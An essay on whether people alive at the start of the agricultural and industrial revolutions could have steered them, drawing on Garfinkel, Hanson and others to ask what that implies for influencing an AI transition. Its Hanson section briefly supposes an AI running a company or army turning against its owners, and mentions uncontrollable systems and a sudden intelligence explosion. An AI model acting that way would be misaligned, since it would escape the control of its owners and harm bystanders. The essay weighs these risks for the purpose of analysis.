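# Whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions show how much individuals can shape an AI transition

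## What the two revolutions were and what it means to influence one

The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed how nearly everyone on Earth lives, and some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause as large a change. Could anyone alive at the start of either revolution have steered what followed, and does the answer carry over to AI? Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson have both cited the two revolutions as reasons to doubt that individuals can do much. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the industrial revolution turn out well for today's world.

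### The shift to farming

The agricultural revolution, which archaeologists also call the Neolithic Revolution, was the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. It began about 12,000 years ago, around the end of the last Ice Age, and people domesticated plants and animals independently in several parts of the world. In the Near East, some communities had begun to settle in one place before anyone farmed. The shift to crops and herds there started in the 10th millennium BCE and took more than two thousand years. Farming reached Greece by about 7000 BCE and then spread northwest across Europe at roughly one kilometre a year, so someone who lived to sixty might have seen it advance sixty kilometres.

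Farming increased the population far more than it improved living standards. Women had more children once they had more food and no longer moved from camp to camp. Deaths later rose too, possibly because people lived crowded together and close to their animals, and population growth slowed again. Total output grew with the population, but output per person did not. David Roodman wrote in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the material standard of living improved little before industry and may even have fallen. The political effects took longest. Larger settled communities needed systems of accounts and then writing, and cities, kings and states appeared thousands of years after farming began.

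### The shift to industry

The industrial revolution, the shift to machine production and sustained economic growth, began in Britain in the second half of the 18th century. Historians still dispute why it happened there and then. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) date the British episode from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. They note that economic historians distinguish it from earlier bursts of prosperity because the growth it started has continued to the present.

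The Industrial Revolution was much faster than the spread of farming but still slow relative to a working life. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines, and engines did not move ships and trains until about a century later. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam brought its gains only after 1830, because the trades that used it early made up a small part of the economy. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, conclude more generally that breakthroughs take decades to affect the whole economy because they bring gains only after other investments.

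The effect on output was nonetheless unprecedented. According to *Eureka all day long*, an article on AI and economic growth, the world economy grew by 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820, five times its earlier pace. Growth reached 1.9% a year by the end of the 19th century and averaged 2.8% in the 20th, enough to double production every 25 years. The economic historian Carl Frey pointed out in a talk at the University of Oxford that income per person also rose, after barely rising anywhere until about 1800.

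Output per worker in Britain rose while real wages stagnated until the middle of the 19th century, and Kishtainy describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay after mills mechanised their trade. Historians disagree about living standards in this period as a whole, but the essay *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* counts death and disease in the fast-growing industrial towns as a serious harm of the early decades. Industrialisation also changed relations between states, because those that industrialised early could defeat and rule those that had not. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot one historian's index of war-making capacity from 2000 BCE onwards, and it rises sharply at the industrial revolution, much as output does.

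### How fast the world grew, and how well anyone knows

Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compared six sets of population estimates and chose HYDE 3.2 as the most reliable. Hanson (1998, revised 2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used world output instead. He treated history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and estimated how long output took to double in each.

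| Era | Population growth a year (Newberry) | People per square kilometre (Newberry) | Doubling time of world output (Hanson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 0% | 0.1 | about 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 0.1% | 0.6 | about 909 years |
| Industry | about 1% | 20 | about 6 to 15 years |

The range for industry reflects Hanson's view that the world was still partway through the change. Output was doubling roughly every 15 years when he wrote, and his model projected that the doubling time would fall to about 6 years. A doubling time of 909 years is equivalent to growth of a little under 0.08% a year, close to Newberry's 0.1%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two estimates rest on similar population data. Hanson's output series follows population closely before industry, and his population figures for the farming era come largely from a 1978 book by Colin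 McEvedy and Richard Jones. Newberry finds the HYDE 3.2 dataset nearly identical to that book, apart from better figures for recent times and some regional additions.

McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for the world before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today, and they joked in their book that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces another widely used set of estimates, for the years from 10,000 to 400 BCE, to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The zero growth rate for foragers is the weakest number in the table. It means that nobody can detect sustained growth, and foraging populations almost certainly rose and fell. Garfinkel does accept with confidence that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution.

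Researchers also dispute whether the two revolutions were distinct events at all. Roodman models long-run growth with the equation g = s × y^B, where y is the size of the population or of world output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster, which can explain why growth is quicker now than in 5000 BCE without any break between eras. He puts B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, answering Garfinkel, also preferred continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer assumptions than three separate eras and because he thought it fitted the years since 1500 much better.

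When Roodman fitted his smooth growth curve to the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was somewhat higher than the model predicted. In his reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he granted that growth may well speed up in episodes, and he was struck by radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in separate regions. If the episodes are real, some people did live at the start of one. If growth merely kept accelerating, historians chose "the start of industry" afterwards, and nobody in 1760 was in a special position to influence what followed.

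### Why AI and not the telephone

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify technologies by the breadth and size of the practically irreversible changes they cause. They reserve their top category, "radically transformative", for change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Most inventions, including famous ones, do not qualify. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but little else. Electricity affected almost every part of life, but they argue that it did not by itself alter the nature of civilisation as farming did, or move measures of human welfare as far as industry did.

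AI might belong with the agricultural and industrial revolutions because it could replace human labour across most kinds of work. The telephone helped people communicate without doing their jobs for them. Other machines did take over jobs, but they also created new ones that people moved into, such as engineer, telephone operator and mechanic. If AI could do the new jobs too, displaced workers would have no obvious work to move into. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that the two revolutions are AI's closest parallels if it ultimately replaces human labour in most domains. Otherwise, he would compare it with electricity or the digital computer, whose effects were broad but typically came gradually.

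Economists disagree about how much growth such a replacement would bring. *Eureka all day long* reports a belief in Silicon Valley that AI will soon lift growth to 20–30% a year, at which rate the world economy would double in less than four years. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all mental labour and total output rises by just 19% over a few decades. At its average 20th-century pace, the world economy grew that much in a little over six years. The gain is so small because the tasks AI cannot do limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human workers, but they think high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. So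 the comparison with farming and industry holds only if AI does most work, probably including much physical work, and the economy can make use of it.

Even then, the parallel would be inexact in some ways. Farming and industry each began in particular regions and lines of work, whereas AI is entering nearly all industries at once, across the globe, as *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) points out.

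In the debate about AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it; a fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years to decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making body at the top, whether a state, a group or an AI. Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very hard to reverse for a very long time. Some writers, including Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, also apply the word to less consequential things, such as the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlasted the typewriters it was made for.

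### What a person might influence

Garfinkel's doubt is about leverage, the power to change an outcome in a foreseeable and lasting way. This takes more than having an effect. A forager who planted one patch of wild wheat and not another may have altered every later harvest in her valley. Her counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had she not acted, could have been large. But she could not have known whether her choice would leave her descendants better or worse off (foreseeability), and a drought or a migration could have wiped out its effects within a century (persistence).

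It also matters what a person influences. One possibility is whether an invention comes at all. Would people still be foraging today if the first cultivators had given up? Another is when it comes, since a person who could never have prevented the steam engine might still have brought it forward or delayed it by twenty years. A third is where it comes. Had industry begun in another country, the world might have ended up with much the same machines but different empires. A fourth is who gains power from the invention, which can vary even within one country. In Manchester, mill owners gained power while hand-loom weavers lost it. The last is which values and institutions come out of the change, such as who may vote, who may own property or other people, and what people owe to strangers.

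The answers to these questions can differ, and evidence about one settles little about another. If we could prove that somebody would soon have built a steam engine without Newcomen, we would learn a good deal about whether and when an individual's work changed the arrival of steam power, but almost nothing about individuals' influence on the laws under which children worked in the mills. Some effects also last longer than others. A delay of twenty years matters a great deal to the people who live through it but is hard to detect after a thousand years, while an institution that survives may still be shaping lives then.

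### Who might do the influencing

The claim that "people could do little" is also incomplete until we specify which people. A private person acts with her own labour and savings. An inventor can make something new, a campaigner can try to change public opinion or the law, and a ruler can give orders. Firms and states are organisations with money and staff that no individual has, and they can outlast their members.

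The two revolutions offer very uneven evidence about these actors. There were no firms or states when farming began, so the episode is evidence about individuals and small communities but not about what a government could have done. Industrial Britain had all six kinds of actor. Vickers and Ziebarth find that governments played an important part in past technological transitions, for good or ill, by building infrastructure and reforming the law. Kishtainy adds that governments now have policy tools that those of the early 19th century lacked, but are largely leaving corporations to choose AI's path. Knowable Magazine reports that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call for deliberate action over who benefits from AI. A reader will understand that call very differently depending on whether she pictures a parliament, a company board or herself taking the action.

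An individual's influence is hard to separate from an organisation's when that individual leads it. A king who grants a charter or a founder who cancels a project makes the decision personally, but the decision has effect mostly because of the position they hold, and someone else in that position could have decided the same way.

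## The argument that individuals have little influence over such changes

Garfinkel raised the example of the Englishman of 1780 in reply to an argument he partly accepted. He was speaking at a conference on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Quite a few of them had begun to move their careers towards AI. He thought their reasoning was that what happens to future generations matters most, that technology will probably make those generations' world very different from ours, and that AI looks likely to bring unusually large changes, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future.

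He largely agreed with the argument's premises. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all changed the world enormously, but he found it very difficult to imagine what an individual could have done early in their development to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect. A technology's long-term importance may be necessary for individuals to have this kind of influence, but it is not sufficient.

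### An altruist in 1750 and a forager in 10,000 BC

Garfinkel made the point again in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), this time imagining one person in 1750 and another in 10,000 BC. He mentioned in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded the interview about a year before it was published, so it reflects his views in about 2019.

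Even if the person in 1750 were rich, English and altruistic, and had somehow guessed that machines were about to transform production, he would have trouble deciding what to do. He could pay engineers to improve the steam engine. If they succeeded, steam power would come a few years sooner, along with the mills, the slums and the eventual rise in incomes, but he would have no good way to tell whether this would leave people in 2000 better off. He could support weavers who lost their trade, which would clearly do good, but mostly to people who would be dead by 1850. He could press Parliament for laws on factory work, but Britain had hardly any factories then, and nobody knew what their worst abuses would be. He might get lucky with any of these, but none seems to offer lasting benefits that he could foresee.

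The person in 10,000 BC is in an even worse position. In a later and fuller interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel imagined someone in the Near East who foresaw that farming would lead to giant empires and autocratic states several thousand years later. She wanted the benefits of farming without them. Garfinkel could not see what she should do.

He thought competition explained much of this. Farming communities could get far more food from the same land, so on average they could expand and take territory from foragers. States that hesitated to industrialise were easier for other states to colonise or pressure. In both cases, a group that refused the new way of producing things weakened itself without stopping others from using it.

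Foresight alone would therefore not have been enough. Everyone would have had to refrain from farming, and nobody in the Neolithic could have organised a collective decision on whether to farm. They would also have had to refrain more or less forever. Garfinkel pointed out that even if people had somehow agreed not to farm for 5,000 years, the agreement would have achieved little in the long run if someone started planting once it broke down.

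### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person has leverage over a change only if she can steer it in a foreseeable and lasting way.
2. People who lived at the start of the agricultural and industrial revolutions could not do this for the effects that mattered most in the long run. (This is the historical premise.)
3. The AI transition resembles those two revolutions in whatever it was that left those people without leverage. (This is the step to AI.)
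4. So individuals today probably have little leverage over the AI transition.

Garfinkel asserted only part of this argument in 2018. He was attacking the inference from "AI will matter enormously" to "working on AI gives us leverage", and for that he needed only the historical premise. If people had no leverage over even one hugely important change in their time, importance doesn't guarantee leverage. The much stronger conclusion that people can do little about AI also requires the step from history to AI, which Garfinkel treated as open. In the interview with Hear This Idea, he called it completely plausible that people can do nothing about a number of the risks from AI, and then explained why one kind of risk might be an exception.

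Two revolutions are also a very small sample, so the fact that people in both had little leverage is, alone, weak grounds for expecting the same a third time. The appeal to competition strengthens the argument because it explains why people had little leverage, and we can check whether that explanation still applies. It seems to apply to some effects of AI. If AI could do nearly all work, including police work, ordinary people might lose political power because no government would need their labour. Garfinkel took this worry seriously. A country that kept human workers to protect its democracy might fall behind countries that didn't. International agreements are more feasible now than they were in 1780, but he was not convinced that they would solve the problem, since such an agreement would have to hold indefinitely.

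Slow adoption might also reduce what an early actor can do. In his 2023 handbook chapter, Garfinkel put the gradual effects of technologies such as electricity down to various frictions and barriers. If AI follows that pattern, a great many decisions by other people will come between what someone does today and the eventual result. (Those people could also correct early mistakes, which is good news for the world but bad news for anyone who hopes to leave a lasting mark on it.)

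### Where Garfinkel thought AI might differ

Garfinkel's main exception was AI safety. Neither earlier revolution carried a comparable risk of sudden catastrophe from machines that nobody could control. People's interests also mostly align on safety, because everyone wants AI systems to do what their users intend. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to make systems safe, or to tell which ones were unsafe, Garfinkel expected that practically everyone would use it. If they found it too late, someone might unknowingly release a dangerous system, and the harm could be permanent, with everyone dead in the extreme case. A researcher who brought the discovery forward by a few years might therefore permanently change the outcome, without having to persuade anyone to act against their own interests.

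This is a real difference, although it depends on safety taking little time or money. Garfinkel described how Microsoft rushed to release a chatbot for its search engine Bing, and how Google's parent company Alphabet rushed to respond, even though such systems often made things up. He found it hard to imagine a company releasing a product that it believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but easier to imagine one ignoring a speculative 0.25% chance of some major catastrophe. So competition could still do harm where the risk is small or disputed, and companies might not use a safety technique in those cases if it takes a lot of time or money.

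War is another possible exception, but a less clear one. Garfinkel guessed that if we could replay the Cold War many times with slightly different starting conditions, the superpowers would use nuclear weapons against each other at least a tenth of the time. That suggests that individual decisions in a crisis can matter enormously, and the same may be true of a conflict over AI. But avoiding war in one decade doesn't prevent it in the next, so the longer the period we consider, the harder it is to say that avoiding war once made a lasting difference.

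After the 2018 talk, an audience member suggested that AI is different because it is a machine for solving problems. Garfinkel thought the best version of this idea was that people may hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they can no longer take it back. But if the handover took a thousand years, he was not optimistic that people working now would have much control over what it looked like. At the time, he did not expect any irreversible point to come soon.

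Another objection, from a reader of the talk, is that a triangular wheel would not have worked, but many different kinds of AI system might become powerful, and the kind that becomes dominant need not be the most effective. This is a good reason to think that the design of AI could go more than one way, but it does not show that anyone can tell in advance which design would be better for the world.

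### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson also doubts that people can do much now, but mainly because he thinks it is too early. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he wrote that people in 1500 could do little to work out how to control the organisations, weapons and other technology of the 20th century. Hanson argued that we likewise know very little about the details of future AI systems and the ventures that will use them. He therefore recommended that people mostly save their resources for later, or work on better ways to control today's organisations. He suggested, for example, decision markets, in which people bet on a decision's consequences.

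Hanson had used an even earlier date in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police intrusions on privacy. The interviewers had suggested that building up a field of researchers now might be worthwhile even if AI was far away. Hanson thought this made sense only if building the field would take roughly as long as the time left before anyone needed it.

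He gave two reasons to wait. People will know more later, including which problems are real, and they will have more money to spend. For example, a hypothetical $1,000 that earns 5% a year after inflation would become about $4,300 in thirty years.

Hanson stresses knowing the details because he thinks controlling past systems has usually depended on them. Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, described an AI that schedules the cars of a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But companies and armies already face coups by human managers, and Hanson thought that existing methods usually cope with them. Competition limits what any one company or army can do to others, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders.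 He made one exception to his advice, for a local intelligence explosion, in which a small project's AI suddenly overtakes the rest of the world and leaves no time to respond.

Hanson's examples test something different from Garfinkel's. A person in 1500 lived more than two centuries before Newcomen's engine and had no idea an industrial revolution was coming. Her helplessness is evidence that people struggle to prepare for technology they have never seen, but not that people are helpless once the change has begun. Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 could have visited a working steam engine. If Garfinkel is right that he too could have done little, then waiting for real systems doesn't reliably give people influence either. Hanson's advice makes most sense if people have little influence now and will have more later, and neither revolution obviously shows that pattern.

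Hanson's advice also depends on how far away advanced AI is. In 2019 he thought it was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. Researchers can now experiment on AI systems that people use every day, so someone who accepts his rule could reasonably conclude that it is time to start. Hanson did not conclude this in 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely used, presumably because he thought it revealed too little about later systems.

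*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, grants that people in 1500 faced one similar difficulty, since complicated things are hard to control. But it lists three features of AI that are missing from that example. The systems may be far more intelligent than any team of people, humanity would probably go extinct if it could not control them, and all this may happen within a decade or two. Hanson rejects these claims, as the post acknowledges, so much of the dispute is about what AI will be like and when it will come, which history cannot settle. But if the claims are true, saving for later could be a disastrous mistake, even if the money grows well.

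Saving is also difficult over long periods. A fund set up in 1500 to help control 20th-century weapons would have had to survive wars, defaults and trustees who wanted to spend it on something else. These risks are much smaller over twenty or thirty years.

### Can anyone predictably influence the distant future?

Hanson's question about the 1500s came up again in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They had already founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as fast as possible, so they have a commercial interest in the view that slowing AI down would do little good.

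Besiroglu thought that we are in a worse position than someone in the 1500s to influence the distant future. Patel had raised the possibility that technology will one day reach a plateau, after which discoveries become extremely hard and values change much less, so someone might hope to influence which values settle in. Besiroglu expected orders of magnitude more change between now and that plateau than between the 1500s and today. He could not find any set of actions that would predictably make things better so far ahead, and he called the effort "pretty hopeless".

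Patel answered that British abolitionists had campaigned against slavery in the 1700s, and that the British Empire then used its power to end it. Erdil did not think the campaign caused slavery to end. He pointed out that Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without British pressure, and argued that industrial economies had made forced labour inefficient. He accepted that earlier people's choices still affect the languages people speak and the religions they hold, but he thought that values depend mostly on the technology and economy of their own time, and that values unsuited to those conditions lose out.

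Garfinkel used competition to explain why people could not refuse farming or machines, but Erdil's argument would also leave them little influence over what later generations think is right. Patel objected that Rome had a highly developed economy in which about a fifth of the population were slaves. Rome is good evidence that a complex economy does not end slavery by itself, but it was not industrial, so Erdil could still be right about industrial economies.

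Erdil also gave an example of people who were right about a technology's importance but predicted its effects badly. Before the Second World War, he said, the British government expected hundreds of thousands of casualties from bombing in the first few weeks. Britain had fewer than that in six years of war. Planners had not realised how many aircraft would be shot down in daylight, how inaccurate bombing would be at night, or how much firefighters could do. Patel pointed out that bombing did become very destructive later, killing 84,000 people in a single night in Tokyo. Both points matter for AI, because the planners were right to worry but a plan based on their estimates would still have been poor.

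For this reason, Erdil recommended that people give less weight to the distant future. His concern was that we can rarely tell how our actions will affect future people, not that they matter less. He still thought some near-term work was useful, such as trying to make current AI systems care about happiness and suffering. He also wanted better institutions, so that people could react to what they learn as AI develops, and he expected detailed plans made today to become obsolete. Better institutions could avoid some of the problems with long-range plans, since the people running them would not need to know in advance what they will face. But Erdil admitted that he did not know how to build this capacity, and an institution is only useful if it survives.

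Erdil agreed with Patel that individuals have more leverage now than in the past. He said their leverage might be orders of magnitude greater than it was 2,000 years ago and still be quite low in absolute terms.

### Is the present the most influential time?

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that we probably don't live at the most influential time in history, meaning the time when resources spent directly on improving the long-run future do the most good. If humanity survives for a very long time, there will be a vast number of other centuries in which people might have more influence. If there are 10,000 centuries in all and we have no reason to single out our own, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000, and we would need extremely strong evidence to become confident that it is. MacAskill also argued that people in the past knew so much less than we do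 that they would often have done better to pass their resources on to us, and that our successors may well say the same about us. This second argument is close to Hanson's case for waiting.

The main reply, made by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that we should consider early centuries more likely than late ones to be decisive. An event that settles humanity's future for good, such as extinction, can happen only once, and afterwards there is little left to influence. Our own century is very early if our descendants could survive for millions of years. If each century has a 1% chance of containing such an event, provided that none has happened yet, then the first century has a 1% chance of being the decisive one. The hundredth has only about 0.37%, because there is a good chance that the matter was settled earlier.

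Ord's reply makes MacAskill's starting odds look too low, but it doesn't show that this century is decisive. Showing that would take evidence about AI and other dangers. People deciding what to do about AI could have plenty of influence even if this century ranked only fiftieth out of 10,000, and they could have very little even if it ranked first, since it's possible that no century offers much.

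### Power, foresight and persistence in a formula

Much of the disagreement is about numbers that nobody has. A simple formula at least shows how they fit together. It is only an illustration, and the figures below are invented:

effect remaining after t years = (change in probability) × (2q − 1) × 2^(−t/h)

The change in probability is how much a person can alter the chance of some outcome, for better or worse. The probability that she alters it in the direction she intends is q. The probability that she alters it in the wrong direction is 1 − q, and the difference between the two is 2q − 1. If she is only guessing, q is 0.5 and the difference is zero. The half-life, h, is the number of years later events take to erase half of the effect.

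Suppose an Englishman in 1780 could change the probability of some outcome by 0.001, which is a lot for one person. Suppose also that he has a 55% chance of choosing the right direction (q = 0.55) and that his effect has a half-life of 100 years. By 2000, 220 years later, the remaining effect is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.22, or about 0.00002 (one in 50,000).

| Change in probability | q | Half-life in years | Effect remaining in 2000 |
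|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 100 | 0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 100 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.00017 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | any | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 25 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 1,000 | 0.00009 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 50 | 0.000009 |

Raising q from 0.55 to 0.9 helps the Englishman almost as much as having ten times the power. Shortening the half-life to 25 years removes about 99% of his remaining effect. The last row could describe a minister with ten times the Englishman's power but even less idea of what will help, whose reforms fade twice as fast. The minister has less effect on the year 2000 than the private citizen in the first row. If q falls below 0.5, the effect is negative, and more power makes it worse.

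Over longer periods, persistence matters most. If an early farmer's influence had a half-life of 1,000 years, less than 1/4,000 of it would remain after 12,000 years. But if AI made some outcomes permanent, the half-life would be practically infinite and the last term would equal 1. The Englishman's 0.00002 would then become 0.0001, which is still small because q would still be 0.55.

The formula assumes that effects fade at a steady rate, but a constitution might survive intact for two centuries and then collapse, and a religion can gain influence as it spreads. The formula also omits how much is at stake, so a small result doesn't by itself show that nothing is worth doing. About 6 billion people were alive in 2000. If the outcome made a large difference to all of them, a 0.00002 chance of securing it was worth as much, on average, as giving the same benefit to 120,000 people for certain,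 which few people achieve in a lifetime. The case against trying therefore depends heavily on foresight, because if q is exactly 0.5, the expected benefit is zero however many people are affected.

### Why Garfinkel still favoured work on AI

This helps explain why Garfinkel doubted the usual argument for working on AI but still recommended the work. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-term impact, so he did not hold AI to that standard. He saw at least plausible ways that research on AI safety or governance could help, and he thought this put it "head and shoulders above most areas". He also estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide were working on these problems in 2018 with very long-term effects in mind, which left more for each new person to do.

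When asked whether the case for any other cause was more decisive, he said no, although it was easier to put a lower limit on the risks of nuclear war and pandemics. Nuclear war has nearly happened, and he thought it would be difficult to be more than 99% sure that humanity would eventually recover from one. He could not set a minimum for the risk from AI as confidently, but he still thought AI was probably or possibly the most promising area. He was much less sure what governments should do about it. He favoured more expertise in government and better contact with the private sector, but hesitated to recommend any substantive policy because he did not know which would help.

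## Whether anyone could have changed how farming arose

Farming is the stronger of Garfinkel's two historical examples. Sustained industrial growth started only once, in Britain, so historians can still wonder whether different Britons would have produced a different result. Farming started independently in several places, so archaeologists can compare these cases and see which outcomes recurred among different people.

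### Farming began in many places

Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, counted about ten independent origins of farming. They thought seven were fairly well understood: the Near East, northern China, southern China, sub-Saharan Africa, the south-central Andes, central Mexico and the eastern United States. New Guinea and the Amazon basin were more doubtful, because plant remains rarely survive there. They expected archaeologists to find a few more centres, but probably not enough to double the list.

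Researchers have two reasons to think that farming began independently in these regions. Farming in each began with local plants, with no early trace of crops from the other centres, and none of the regions seems to have had farming neighbours at the time. People in the eastern United States were growing sunflowers, marsh elder and a local squash about 6,000 years ago. Maize from Mexico reached them some 4,000 years later and remained a minor crop for another 900 years.

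*Unravelling domestication*, a more recent overview, likewise describes people taking up farming and herding independently in tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, and rejects any single explanation for all these cases. The dates below for Chinese crops come from that overview, and the other dates come from Richerson and colleagues.

| Region | Early crops | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
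| Near East | wheat, barley | domestication began about 11,600 years ago |
| Mexico and Central America | squash, maize | squash about 10,000 years ago, maize about 6,200 |
| Northern China | two kinds of millet | plants were changing by 6,500 years ago |
| Central China | rice | plants were changing about 6,000 years ago |
| Eastern United States | sunflower, marsh elder, squash | about 6,000 years ago |

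These dates do not all mark the same event. Richerson and colleagues describe advanced farming in northern China 8,500 years ago, two thousand years before the table's date for millet. Part of this gap may exist because people can cultivate a plant for a long time before it looks different from its wild relatives.

With so many separate origins, it is hard to believe that farming depended on any particular person. Even if each of the seven well-understood regions had had only a 50% chance of developing it, at least one would have succeeded 127 times out of 128. (This treats the regions as separate gambles. In fact they all depended on the same warm climate, so a return of the ice could have stopped every one of them.)

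We can infer much less from the evidence about when and where farming would arise. The earliest and latest dates in the table are more than 5,000 years apart, and a region that farmed early could have a large population long before its neighbours did. Someone who brought farming forward by a thousand years in one place might have changed who later ruled whom. But she would have had to speed up a process that was probably too slow for her to notice in order to do that on purpose.

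### How slowly wheat and barley changed

When wild wheat or barley ripens, its ears shatter, dropping the grain on the ground where it can sprout. Mutations in two genes keep the ears of domestic varieties whole until someone threshes them. In the wild, a plant that keeps its grain is at a disadvantage, but it does well if people harvest late and sow part of what they bring home. So farmers could have favoured non-shattering plants without meaning to.

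Archaeologists can tell wild barley from domestic barley by the scars left where the ear broke apart, which are smooth on wild barley and rough on domestic barley. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, examined these scars at two sites in southern Jordan. People lived at one site, el-Hemmeh, from about 9400 to 8700 BCE and again from about 7500 to 7000 BCE. In the earlier period, both barley and emmer, an early kind of wheat, were still wild. A few barley scars were rough, but so are about a tenth of the scars on wild barley today. By the later period, both crops were domestic. Non-shattering ears became dominant across the Fertile Crescent, an arc of farmland through the Near East, only between 7500 and 6300 BCE.

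If the share of non-shattering ears rose from 10% to 90% over 1,200 years, the shortest gap between the two periods at el-Hemmeh, a single farmer would have seen it rise by an average of 2 percentage points over thirty years of work. If the change followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a mutation typically does, the rise would have been less than 3 points even in the fastest thirty years.

A farmer would have learned even less from grain size. The average barley grain at el-Hemmeh was 2.40 mm broad in the earlier period and 2.47 mm in the later one, but individual grains often differed from the average by 0.4 mm or more. Whitlam and colleagues also measured carbon isotopes in the grains, which indicate how much water a plant had. Larger grains tended to come from better-watered plants, so a farmer who saved her biggest grains for seed might partly have been selecting grains from the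 wettest part of her field.

El-Hemmeh shows only two points in time, however, and the change between them could have been quick. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, researchers once took the early finds as evidence of quick domestication through strong, deliberate selection, but richer finds now suggest that people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years, and that domestic traits could take thousands more to become fixed. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, report that opinion has been moving towards slow and unconscious domestication, although scholars still disagree about how long it took and how far people intended it.

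*When half is more than the whole* disputes the slow account of domestication. It questions how archaeologists classify shattering and non-shattering remains, which provide much of the evidence for that account, and it treats larger seeds as a later improvement to crops that were already domestic. If this is right, early farmers may have had real control over their plants, but they still could not have known what farming would do to their descendants.

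One group may have tried farming long before it took hold. *Evolution and origin of bread wheat* dates Ohalo II, a camp on the shore of the Sea of Galilee, to about 23,000 years ago. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* argues that its inhabitants cultivated cereals on a small scale. They had sickle blades, their plant remains included many likely weeds, and more of their cereal ears were non-shattering than a wild stand would normally produce. There is no sign that cultivation continued, though archaeologists lack plant remains from the sites that came immediately afterwards. Wheat and barley became fully domestic only some ten thousand years later, so if the people of Ohalo II did cultivate cereals, their work seems to have had no lasting effect.

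### Why farming was hard to start and then hard to refuse

Richerson and colleagues explain such a failure by arguing that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory after it.

Greenland ice cores show that the ice-age climate was far less stable than today's, with sharp warm or cold spells that could last just a decade or two. Floods and droughts that farmers now expect once a century might have come once a decade. The air also held less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 when the present warm period began, so plants grew less. A community might have survived a run of bad harvests, but it also needed better crops, a balanced diet and new ways of dividing work, and the climate kept changing before anyone could finish developing them.

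Events at the end of the ice age fit this account. People in the Near East had settled in villages and were gathering wild cereals. When the cold returned for roughly a thousand years, they went back to a more mobile life. People there began to domesticate those cereals after the climate became warm and stable, about 11,600 years ago. The climate seems to have mattered more than anything these villagers decided.

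Farming then became compulsory, on this view, through the competition for land that Garfinkel also described. As farmers grew in number, they bought out their foraging neighbours, persuaded them to farm or drove them away, and they also killed much of the game that foragers lived on. Richerson and colleagues add an estimate of how fast the land would fill up, using a standard equation for population growth:

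dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the number of people, K is the number the land can feed, and r is how fast the population grows when there is plenty of room. As N approaches K, growth slows to nothing. Solving the equation gives the time needed for the population to rise from a fraction a of the maximum to a fraction b:

t = (1/r) × ln[b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b))]

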